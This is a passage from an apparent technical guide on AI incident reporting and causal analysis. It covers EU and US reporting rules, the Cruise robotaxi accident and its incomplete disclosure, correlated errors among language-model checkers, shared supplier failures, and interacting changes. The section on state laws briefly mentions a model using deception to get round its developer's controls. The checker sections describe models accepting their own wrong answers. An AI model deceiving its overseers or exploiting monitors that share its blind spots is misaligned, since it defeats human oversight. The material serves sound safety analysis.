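Once the duty applies, a provider will have to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system probably caused it. Until it reports, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An engineer at such a bank who deleted the stray letters from the store within an hour might stop the leak but also destroy the evidence. Copying the store first would preserve it.

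If the language model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, its developer has had a separate duty to report since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine such developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In the leak, the bank's own search supplied the letters, so the developer would probably have nothing to report. If the model had reproduced the letters from its training data, the developer might have a duty to report and would need the bank's logs to find out.

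A national authority may also be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model. It can then ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. In a control structure, this is a feedback line from the model's developer to a regulator that has no direct contact with the developer.

#### Longer deadlines under discussion

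The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches still applied in December 2026, but it may change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. They would give companies 96 hours, require a report only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, and have each country set up a single entry point for reports under different laws. As of 24 November, the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until it does.

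The proposal would spare banks and regulators a lot of paperwork, but it would also remove some useful feedback. One misdirected letter might not reach the higher threshold, so a regulator might never learn that ten banks using the same search software had each misdirected one. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its definition of a serious incident generally requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect near-miss reports, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

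### When the deadline starts too late

Most of these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a problem, so they do not shorten the time before that. In the 2026 case of an Australian Medicare portal, the access took place in June but was not discovered until August. Notice followed in September and a hearing in October. A shorter reporting deadline could have brought the notice forward to August, but it would not have shortened the roughly two months before discovery, or the bank's six weeks of unnoticed refunds.

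An analyst should record four dates for every regulator in the control structure: when the fault began, when the company noticed it, when the regulator heard about it, and when the regulator acted. The analyst should first examine the longest gap between consecutive dates.

### State laws for the largest AI developers

Two American states require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition but allows 72 hours for reporting.

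Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so neither law would cover the bank's leak. However, one clause covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The developer has to report such behaviour even if nobody has been hurt, which gives the regulator a chance to act before a loss.

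### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Prompt reports are of little use if they leave out the most important fact. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Orders from several regulators and a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for the boards of Cruise and GM give an unusually full account of an accident there and its aftermath.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a junction against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her partly underneath.

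The engineering consultancy Exponent, which analysed the accident for the same report, found that the car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging the woman, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over was a safety feature, since a car stopped in traffic after a minor collision can cause another accident. Like the reactor computer in Leveson's example, the software followed an instruction that was sensible in itself but dangerous in the system's actual state. Its process model included a side collision but not the person under the car. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

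#### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff planned to rely on a video of the accident to show what had happened, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging themselves. Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written reports it sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, one day and ten days after the accident.

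California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the footage Cruise showed it at a meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another agency that the car had then moved again, and it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video at the meeting. Whichever account is right, nobody at Cruise told the officials about the second movement, the fact they most needed, so their process model was of a car that had braked hard and stayed where it was.

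On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Until then, Cruise kept running driverless cars on public roads with the fault still in their software. Cruise's silence explains only part of the delay, because the DMV had the full video for the last 11 days. A CAST investigator would ask what the DMV did in those 11 days and why it had to rely on Cruise for the footage.

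#### Separating the consequences

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service throughout the United States. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision. It also paused driving with people at the wheel, and its chief executive resigned that month. Regulators and prosecutors imposed penalties over the following year.

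| Consequence | Due to the driving fault | Due to the incomplete disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | Yes: the DMV found the cars unsafe for public operation | Yes: the DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| Withdrawal of the fleet, October and November 2023 | Partly | Partly |
| Software recall, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| $112,500 settlement with California's Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | No | Yes |
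| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, September 2024 | No | Yes |
| $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | No | Yes: Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

All three financial penalties, $2,112,500 in total, were for information Cruise had left out. The driving fault appears to have cost the company more. Press reports put Cruise's private settlement with the injured woman at $8 million or more, which would be several times the penalties combined.

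The DMV gave safety and misrepresentation as separate grounds for the suspension, and either might have been enough, so nobody can say how long Cruise would have been off the road if it had described the dragging on 3 October. An analyst also can't safely blame the accident for the end of the business. When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

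The two faults also had different causes. The first came from the software that classified collisions. Quinn Emanuel's report attributed the second to poor leadership, errors of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. A better collision detector would not have fixed these problems. The report did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. However, Cruise and GM had commissioned it, so its more favourable conclusions call for a little caution, and ten months later Cruise made its admission to federal prosecutors.

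An analyst could draw two bow-tie diagrams, one whose top event is the car moving off with a person underneath and one whose top event is a regulator receiving an incomplete account. A control structure shows how the two events are connected. The DMV's power to suspend permits was a safeguard against a second accident of the same kind, and Cruise weakened that safeguard by giving the DMV an incomplete account.

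EU law also treats incomplete disclosure as a separate fault. If the AI Office closes a case because a company has promised improvements, it can reopen the case if it finds that the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. It can also fine a company for supplying such information in reply to a request. The Italian regulator fined OpenAI partly for a missing notice, though a court later annulled the fine.

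The bank should therefore begin its first report on the leak with the worst fact its staff know, which is that the assistant quoted customers' private letters in replies to about 2,000 other customers. If nobody has counted the replies properly yet, the bank should call the figure an estimate and say when it will provide a better one.

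## Testing whether safeguards share a dependency

California's DMV was a weak safeguard against a second Cruise accident partly because it relied on Cruise for its information. Safeguards inside a company can also have hidden dependencies, as the bank's second model did, though usually not because anyone concealed them. When one cause makes several parts or barriers fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple bow-tie diagram does not show such causes, so an analyst has to look for them another way.

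### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose the bank runs two similar checkers, and each misses 10 per cent of wrong drafts. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of wrong drafts (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) will get past both.

Reliability engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s, for nuclear plants, to do without that assumption. It splits each checker's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that defeat both checkers at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If each checker misses a share Q of the errors, then:

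- share that both miss = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, the result is 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 2.64 per cent, more than two and a half times the figure for independent checkers. Most of this comes from the first term, which does not shrink if the bank adds more similar checkers.

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
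|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1.40% | 0.59% |
| 0.2 | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 0.46 | 4.89% | 4.62% |
| 0.9 | 9.01% | 9.00% |

When β is 0.2, even a hundred similar checkers would all miss the same 2 per cent of errors, while two independent ones would both miss only 1 per cent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) makes this argument about using one AI system to audit another. Its formula counts independent misses only when the shared cause is absent, which changes the joint miss rate for two checkers from 2.64 to 2.65 per cent.

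Choosing a value for β is difficult. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected values of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. They calculated about 0.46 for a panel of nine language models from seven model families, assuming that each misses 10 per cent. They call the comparison indicative, because the models were judging text, not auditing, and 0.46 is the highest value that fits the data. Even so, an analyst who used a figure from electronics could be far too optimistic.

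The same problem affects the bow-tie calculation for decimal-point errors, which used an assumed miss rate of 10 per cent for the second model. Suppose the second model uses the same base model as the assistant and misses 60 per cent of the assistant's errors. The payment tool would then accept 15 wrong instructions a year instead of 2.5. If reconciliation still missed a fifth of them, three errors a year would stay uncorrected instead of one every two years.

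Both miss rates could come from careful tests. Staff might have measured the 10 per cent rate by planting errors in drafts, but the errors people invent may differ from those a language model makes and then overlooks. A test of the second model should therefore include wrong drafts that the assistant produced.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

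In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

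Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students and that the experiment had not followed the method's development and testing rules closely enough. They argued that a more disciplined process might have removed many of the faults. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson wrote that the experiment tested only one narrow claim, that separately written versions fail independently. They had concluded that the method's reliability might be lower than calculations based on independence suggested, not that the method was useless.

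The objections are good reasons not to apply the figure of 1,255 to other projects. But they don't justify assuming that versions fail independently, because nobody had shown that professionals working under stricter rules would make unrelated mistakes. Later theory also explained how programs with no code in common can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate versions tend to fail on the same hard ones, as Ghanem and Al-Bander explain.

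### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models usually have more in common than the students' programs did, including much of their training text. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases where the correct choice was known. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. They were wrong on the same case 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

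If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). With an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56, this is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60 per cent. The bank's figure of 60 per cent could therefore be realistic even if the second model came from another supplier. The comparison is rough, because the correlation comes from models that were judging the same pairs of answers, not checking one another's work.

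An earlier and much larger study measured whether models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two sets of multiple-choice results:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. The agreement percentages do not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, so an analyst cannot use them as a checker's miss rate.

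#### Nine judges, two votes

Many companies use panels of models to judge other models' output. A panel's size can be misleading, and analysts often convert it to an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

- equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the human majority only 90.9 per cent of the time, though the annotators often disagreed with one another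 about these items.

The average correlation between pairs can also fail to show how often all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose three checkers each miss 100 out of 1,000 errors, and each pair has 20 misses in common. If those are the same 20 errors for every pair, 20 errors get past all three checkers, but if the three sets of 20 don't overlap, none do. The pairwise figures are identical in both cases, so the analyst has to count the errors that all the checkers miss.

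Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. No voting rule could have produced a correct answer to those problems from the models' responses. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

#### Hard cases or shared habits?

Models can fail together because a case is hard or because they have the same weaknesses, and studies differ on how much each contributes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found items that all 32 models got wrong, but cautions that differences in difficulty could produce such clusters. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study based partly on the cooperative card game Hanabi, three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their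 errors were independent, depending on the model. Difficulty accounted for most of this increase, but some of the more accurate models showed a further increase that mixing different models would remove.

Kohli attributed only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to difficulty, or 13.5 per cent with a finer division of the items. Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models on their main test. The disagreement may come from how they measured difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among people, and Hossain and colleagues used the errors of weaker models. Neither measure necessarily identifies what is hard for a strong model.

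The cause does not change how many errors get through at the bank, but it does affect how the bank can fix them. Switching to a different supplier may help with a weakness specific to one model, but it will help much less if customers' messages are ambiguous or the policy document is wrong.

### When one model checks another

A model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it produced that answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to accept, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

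Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the second model misses 10 per cent of other models' errors, those multipliers imply that it would miss about 20 to 49 per cent of its own. The payment tool would then accept about 5 to 12 wrong instructions a year, fewer than the 15 in the example but at least twice the original estimate. Nobody has shown that the medical results apply to refunds, so the bank should treat these figures as a reason to test and not as a forecast.

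Using a checker from a different model family seems to help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking by a model from another family improved results more than self-checking or checking by a model from the same family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, including their own answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 21 judges of shopping data. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, which is lower but still far from independence.

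A second checker's greater ability can be mistaken for independence from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Song also could not verify some of the same-model records.

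A checker that uses the same model as the system it checks can still be useful if it has new evidence or examines the answer differently. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how such a checker can compare several attempts at a task, focus on one claim, or look up a source that the original answer left out. The checker will still miss an error if it does not examine the relevant claim or if the evidence cannot show whether that claim is true.

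The March refunds are an example of the second problem. A model from another company would probably have approved them too, because the draft did match the passage. A short program that compared each charge's date with the policy's dates would have had a better chance of catching the error. It would not be completely independent either, since it would fail if staff had left the old policy's end date out of the store. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly warn that checking programs that contain no AI can share a data source or a mistake in the specification with the system they check.

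#### The vote can fail too

A vote among models adds another component, the program that combines their answers. If that program fails on a share v of requests, the system fails at least that often.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among three models in a system that reads official chemical hazard statements from web pages. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini did not fail in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. It protected against the Qwen model's errors but was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers calculated that if the voting program itself failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would largely lose its advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash.

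If Gemini's and Qwen's errors had been independent in this experiment, about three runs should have had failures by both models, but at most one did. This illustrates that correlation varies with the task, although the experiment covered only nine substances, and all of Gemini's failures came from one of them.

### Shared suppliers

Two safeguards that use unrelated models can still fail together if they run in the same data centre or get their passwords from the same program. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) include data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in the AI supply chain. They warn that an attack on this chain can affect otherwise unrelated organisations.

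Timing alone rarely proves that several failures had a common cause. The investigator needs to identify the shared dependency and show how its failure reached each service. Investigators have done this much more fully for some recent events than for others.

| Event | Shared item | Evidence of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | DNS records for a database service in one region | Shown, with a detailed mechanism |
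| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | None identified | Timing only |
| LiteLLM, March and October 2026 | A software package and the credentials it holds | Shown for users who installed a malicious version |

#### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, many websites and apps failed because of a fault in Amazon's us-east-1 region in Virginia. Amazon traced the fault to DynamoDB, a database service that many other services rely on. Amazon ran three separate copies of a program that updates the addresses in DynamoDB's DNS records, so that one could take over if another failed.

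One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets at the same time, deleted the set that the first had just put into use. DynamoDB's regional address then pointed to no servers, and the automatic system could not repair it. Engineers restored the record in about three hours, but some dependent services took much longer to recover.

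The redundant copies were updating the same record, and their interaction caused the failure. Tech Trenches, a software blog, points out that a customer with a main system and a backup in that region would have lost both. A third system there would not have helped, but a tested backup in another region might have.

#### Three outages on one day

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, according to Tech Trenches. A company that used one as a backup for another might have found both down. The blog identifies no shared supplier or fault, so the overlap is a reason to look for one but doesn't show that one exists.

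Some overlaps will happen by chance. If three services each had an incident on one day in five, independently of one another, all three would have one on the same day about three times a year (0.2³ × 365). The incidents could also be connected without a shared supplier, for example if users leaving one service overloaded another. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would compare exact start times, traffic and the providers' accounts of what failed.

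Analysts at the research firm Forrester concluded that failures at Claude, Microsoft 365, several American banks and air traffic control were ordinary failures in very complex systems. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* reports their conclusion and describes the speculation about coordinated attacks that followed the failures. People often suspect a single cause when well-known services fail within a short time of each other.

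#### The gateway as a shared weakness

LiteLLM is a gateway program that lets a company use several AI providers and switch between them when one fails. In March 2026, attackers stole the token for publishing LiteLLM and released two malicious versions. On 21 October, another malicious version appeared on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Tech Trenches reports that LiteLLM was still downloaded 92 million times a month, although this figure does not measure how many users installed a malicious version.

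The October version stole credentials and, according to the first public report of the problem, copied the database tables where a gateway stores its keys for every provider. A company with three AI providers could therefore have lost all three keys at once. LiteLLM investigated and found that the attacker wanted those keys.

The attackers got in through ordinary weaknesses. Someone had put a master key in a public code repository in May and nobody had revoked it, an owner's access token had more permissions than it needed, and the developers had relaxed a release check that week to publish more often. A CAST investigator would ask why the developers needed to publish faster and who had the authority to refuse.

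A gateway is still a reasonable defence against a supplier's outage, but an analyst who adds it to a bow-tie diagram as a barrier should also list it as a shared dependency of every model behind it.

#### A decision can be a common cause

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export directive, and Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Tech Trenches reports that Fable also disappeared from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and that Amazon removed both models from its own service at Anthropic's request. Fable returned to Copilot 19 days later.

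Buying the same model through two hosts helps protect against some technical faults. In 2025, for example, a routing fault sent up to 16 per cent of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers on Anthropic's platform, but at most 0.18 per cent on Amazon's. Using two hosts does not protect against a decision to withdraw the model from both.

### How to test for a shared dependency

The analyst first makes a table of everything each barrier needs to work. For the bank, we assume that both models come from one supplier and that the bank reaches them through one gateway.

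| Dependency | Second model | Spending limit | Reconciliation and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Same company as the language model | The bank | The bank |
| Model | Same base model as the language model | None | None |
| Data | The draft and the passages behind it | The proposed amount | Payment log and account entries |
| Credentials | Same gateway key as the language model | Payment administrator's account | Payment administrator's account |
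| Staff | The people who maintain the policy store | Managers | Managers |
| Assumption | The passages are in force | Dangerous mistakes are large | A matching entry means a correct payment |

The analyst then marks every overlap, including overlaps between a barrier and the component it is supposed to check. In this table, the second model has the same supplier, base model, passages, key and staff as the language model. The spending limit and the reconciliation both depend on one administrator's account, so anyone who misused that account might be able to raise the limit and alter the payment log.

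The overlap in the last row is the easiest to miss. All three barriers rely on something else having already established whether the bank owes the refund, so they could let the March refunds through even if they had different suppliers and staff.

Suppliers may refuse to say which base model or data they use. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that an auditor who cannot find out should not count the safeguards as independent. They also recommend keeping a record of what was actually running, because a system can load settings that differ from its documentation. Analysts should test claims of isolation in the same way, since AI agents assumed to be isolated turned out to be communicating during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

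#### Failing the shared item on purpose

A list of overlaps does not show what happens when something fails. The analyst can find out by causing each failure in a test copy of the system with the payment tool disconnected from real accounts:

1. Choose one shared item and write down which barriers should keep working without it.
2. Make the item stop, for example by revoking the gateway key.
3. Restore it, then make it give a plausible wrong result, for example by putting an outdated policy in the test store.
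4. Record what each barrier did, whether a payment would have gone out, and how long staff took to notice.
5. Change the design if the result differs from the prediction, and repeat the test.

Steps 2 and 3 can have very different results. If the shared base model stops, the language model cannot propose a refund and the second model cannot approve one. Customers have to wait, but the bank pays no wrong refunds as long as the payment tool refuses unapproved requests. If the base model keeps running but misreads amounts, the language model may propose a wrong refund and the second model may approve it. A gateway that switches suppliers only after an error message would not switch, because it would receive a normal reply.

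The bank can test people and assumptions too. It could put a known mismatch in the nightly report while the usual manager is away and see whether anyone acts on it. To test the assumption about policies, staff could submit a claim that the old policy allows and the current one forbids. That test would have revealed the March fault on the first day.

For barriers that sometimes miss errors, the analyst also needs to count how many errors they miss together. Suppose the bank gives two checkers 1,000 wrong drafts, including as many of the assistant's own errors as staff can collect, and each checker misses 100. If the checkers failed independently, about 10 drafts would get past both. If 26 get past both, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.2. If 60 get past both, β is about 0.6, and a third checker of the same kind would be nearly useless.

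The count does not distinguish shared weaknesses from hard cases. To learn more, the bank can replace the second model, give the replacement the same drafts and see which misses remain. It should also repeat the test after a supplier updates either model, because the overlap may have changed even if each model's accuracy has not.

### What diversity costs

A second supplier costs money even when nothing fails. Tech Trenches lists the costs of writing instructions for two model families, testing on both, and holding a second contract. Xing and Lin add the computing, energy and equipment needed to run redundant systems, and suggest using more checks when the risk is high and fewer when it is low. Kolt and colleagues note that a company can save money by adapting one expensive model for many uses, but that the model's defects can then appear in all of them.

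Diversity can also make a system less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones and obtained a panel worth 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the smaller panel. The weaker models made different mistakes, but also more of them. In Song's experiment, a cheap outside reviewer scored no higher than the original model reviewing in a fresh session.

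Each extra supplier also brings another set of credentials to protect and another company that may see customers' data. If the bank adds a gateway to manage them, it has to protect the gateway too.

For decimal-point errors, a second supplier may not be worth the cost. If it reduced the second model's miss rate from 60 to 10 per cent, the payment tool would accept 2.5 wrong instructions a year instead of 15. Each wrong payment is at most €200, so the bank would save at most €2,500 a year, even if it recovered none of the money. A simple rule in the payment tool that no refund may exceed the original fee would stop all of these errors without another model.

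A second supplier would probably not have prevented the €108,000 loss from the outdated policy either, because preventing it required a check that did not rely on the retrieved passage.

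## Finding the cause when components are opaque and interact

The bank can list what its own barriers depend on and then break things on purpose in a test copy. This gets harder when nobody can see inside a component, when other companies run part of the chain, or when components change one another's effects. An investigator has to deal with each of these difficulties differently, even though people tend to call them all "complexity".

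The bank cannot look up why the assistant followed the old policy in March, because nobody can read a language model's reasons from its internal numbers. But staff can test whether the old passage was the cause. Suppose they rerun 100 of the March claims with the passage removed, and the assistant now refuses 96 of them. This shows that the passage caused those refunds, though not how the model works. Staff should also rerun the same claims with nothing changed, because a language model's output can vary between runs.

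Experiments are less reliable when no single party sees the whole chain. The bank cannot see the supplier's servers, so if the supplier changes something on them, the same experiment may give a different result a month later and the bank will not know why. The bank needs an agreement that the supplier will tell it about these changes.

Components would still interact even if all of them were transparent. An engineer could have read every line of the program that controlled the chemical reactor in Leveson's example and found that it met its specification.

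### Cascades of components and of stakeholders

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how divided control and interactions arise together. In a "component cascade", effects build up as data passes from one component to the next. For example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employee's moment of stress ends up in a formal report.

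A stakeholder cascade is the same chain described in terms of the organisations that control it. The system may add saved preferences, a developer's instructions and the platform's rules to a user's message before the model processes it. Each party knows the text it contributed, but usually nobody sees the whole input. An open model helps only partly, because the software around it can still be closed.

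Neumann and Singh argue that current audits miss these effects. An audit of the model leaves out whatever customers later attach to it. An audit of the finished service may record a harm without showing which combination of components produced it.

Earlier research claims that AI supply chains are not modular. An investigator can examine one part of a modular system separately, but a failure in a non-modular system may come from the way two components interact. Components can form loops, call one another repeatedly or run only under certain conditions. An AI agent that chooses its tools as it works may assemble a different chain of components for each request.

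Neumann and Singh write that some supply chains can be separated into parts, but later that all of them have non-modular interactions, so the scope of their claim is unclear. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how large the interactions are. The weaker version, that only some systems can be separated into parts, seems the right one to measure against, so an investigator has to test whether a particular system can be.

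### Entanglement before large language models

Software engineers knew about this problem well before companies built services on large language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called it entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns the weight for each input in combination with the others, so when one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too.

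They also warned against using one model to correct another. If a team trains a second model to compensate for the first one's mistakes, improving the first later can make the whole system worse, because the second still corrects for mistakes the first no longer makes.

Nushi and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects assigning blame to components in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. Their system captioned photographs in three stages. One component listed words for what was in the picture, another built candidate sentences from those words, and a third ranked the sentences and chose one. The researchers paid online workers to correct a stage's output, for example by deleting the word for an object that was not in the photograph. They then ran the later stages on the corrected output and had people judge the final caption.

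Correcting one stage's output by hand and passing it to the next stage shows how much repairing that stage would help the user, which testing the stage alone cannot show. In the captioning system, better output from an early stage sometimes left the caption no better or made it worse. The bank could use this method by having staff pick the right policy passage for a few hundred claims and giving those passages to the language model. People must be able to recognise correct output at each stage, so the method works for passages and captions but not for the numbers inside a model.

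### A worked example: two changes that fail together

Suppose the bank makes two changes to the refund assistant in the same week. A new document index cuts policies into shorter passages, which sometimes separates a rule from the date it took effect. A new prompt drops an old instruction to send a claim to staff if the passage has no date, because such passages used to be rare. The bank then measures the share of claims that the assistant decides wrongly under each combination:

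| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 1% | 1.5% |
| New index | 1.5% | 12% |

Each change adds half a point by itself, but together they add 11 points. The remaining 10 points come from the interaction between them (12 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1).

How much of the 11 points is due to the new prompt? There are at least three defensible answers, and by symmetry they are the same for the index:

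| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would this change have done alone? | 1.5 − 1 | 0.5 points |
| How much would undoing it now remove? | 12 − 1.5 | 10.5 points |
| What is its share, if the shares must add up to the total? | (0.5 + 10.5) ÷ 2 | 5.5 points |

The last figure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. It averages a change's effect over every order in which the changes could have been made. If the index had come first, the rate would have risen from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and then to 12 per cent with the prompt. Anyone comparing the rates before and after each change would have blamed the prompt for 10.5 points and the index for 0.5, but would have blamed the index if the prompt had come first.

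The methods give different answers because they treat the 10-point interaction differently. Undoing either change removes the whole interaction, so adding the two resulting drops counts it twice and gives 21 points, although the actual rise was 11. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to each change, and testing one change alone leaves it out.

A manager who wants to stop wrong decisions tonight needs the figure of 10.5 points, the gain from undoing either change alone. The manager can undo whichever is easier, because undoing the other as well would gain only another half point. Someone who has to split a bill between the supplier of the index and the author of the prompt needs figures that add up to the total, such as 5.5 points each.

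A Shapley share is a poor guide to repair. Suppose the rate had risen to 12 per cent with either change alone or with both. Each change's share would still be 5.5 points, but undoing only one would leave the rate at 12 per cent.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed the danger. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1.5 per cent from one of 1 per cent at the usual level of significance, the bank would need about 7,700 claims for each version. About a hundred claims for each version would be enough to distinguish 12 per cent from 1.5 per cent, but only if the bank tested the two changes together. With ten changes there are 1,024 combinations, so the bank would have to choose which to test, starting with changes that affect the same data.

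### Three overlapping faults in serving Claude

Investigators of real failures rarely start with such a tidy table. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an investigation that found three overlapping faults, all in the software and servers that run its Claude models. Users began to complain in early August 2025 that the models were giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened the investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent.

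| Fault | Models | Routes | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform, and far less often Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | From 5 August; Anthropic began the repair on 4 September and finished it on all routes by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform | 25 to 28 August for Opus, and to 2 September for Sonnet |
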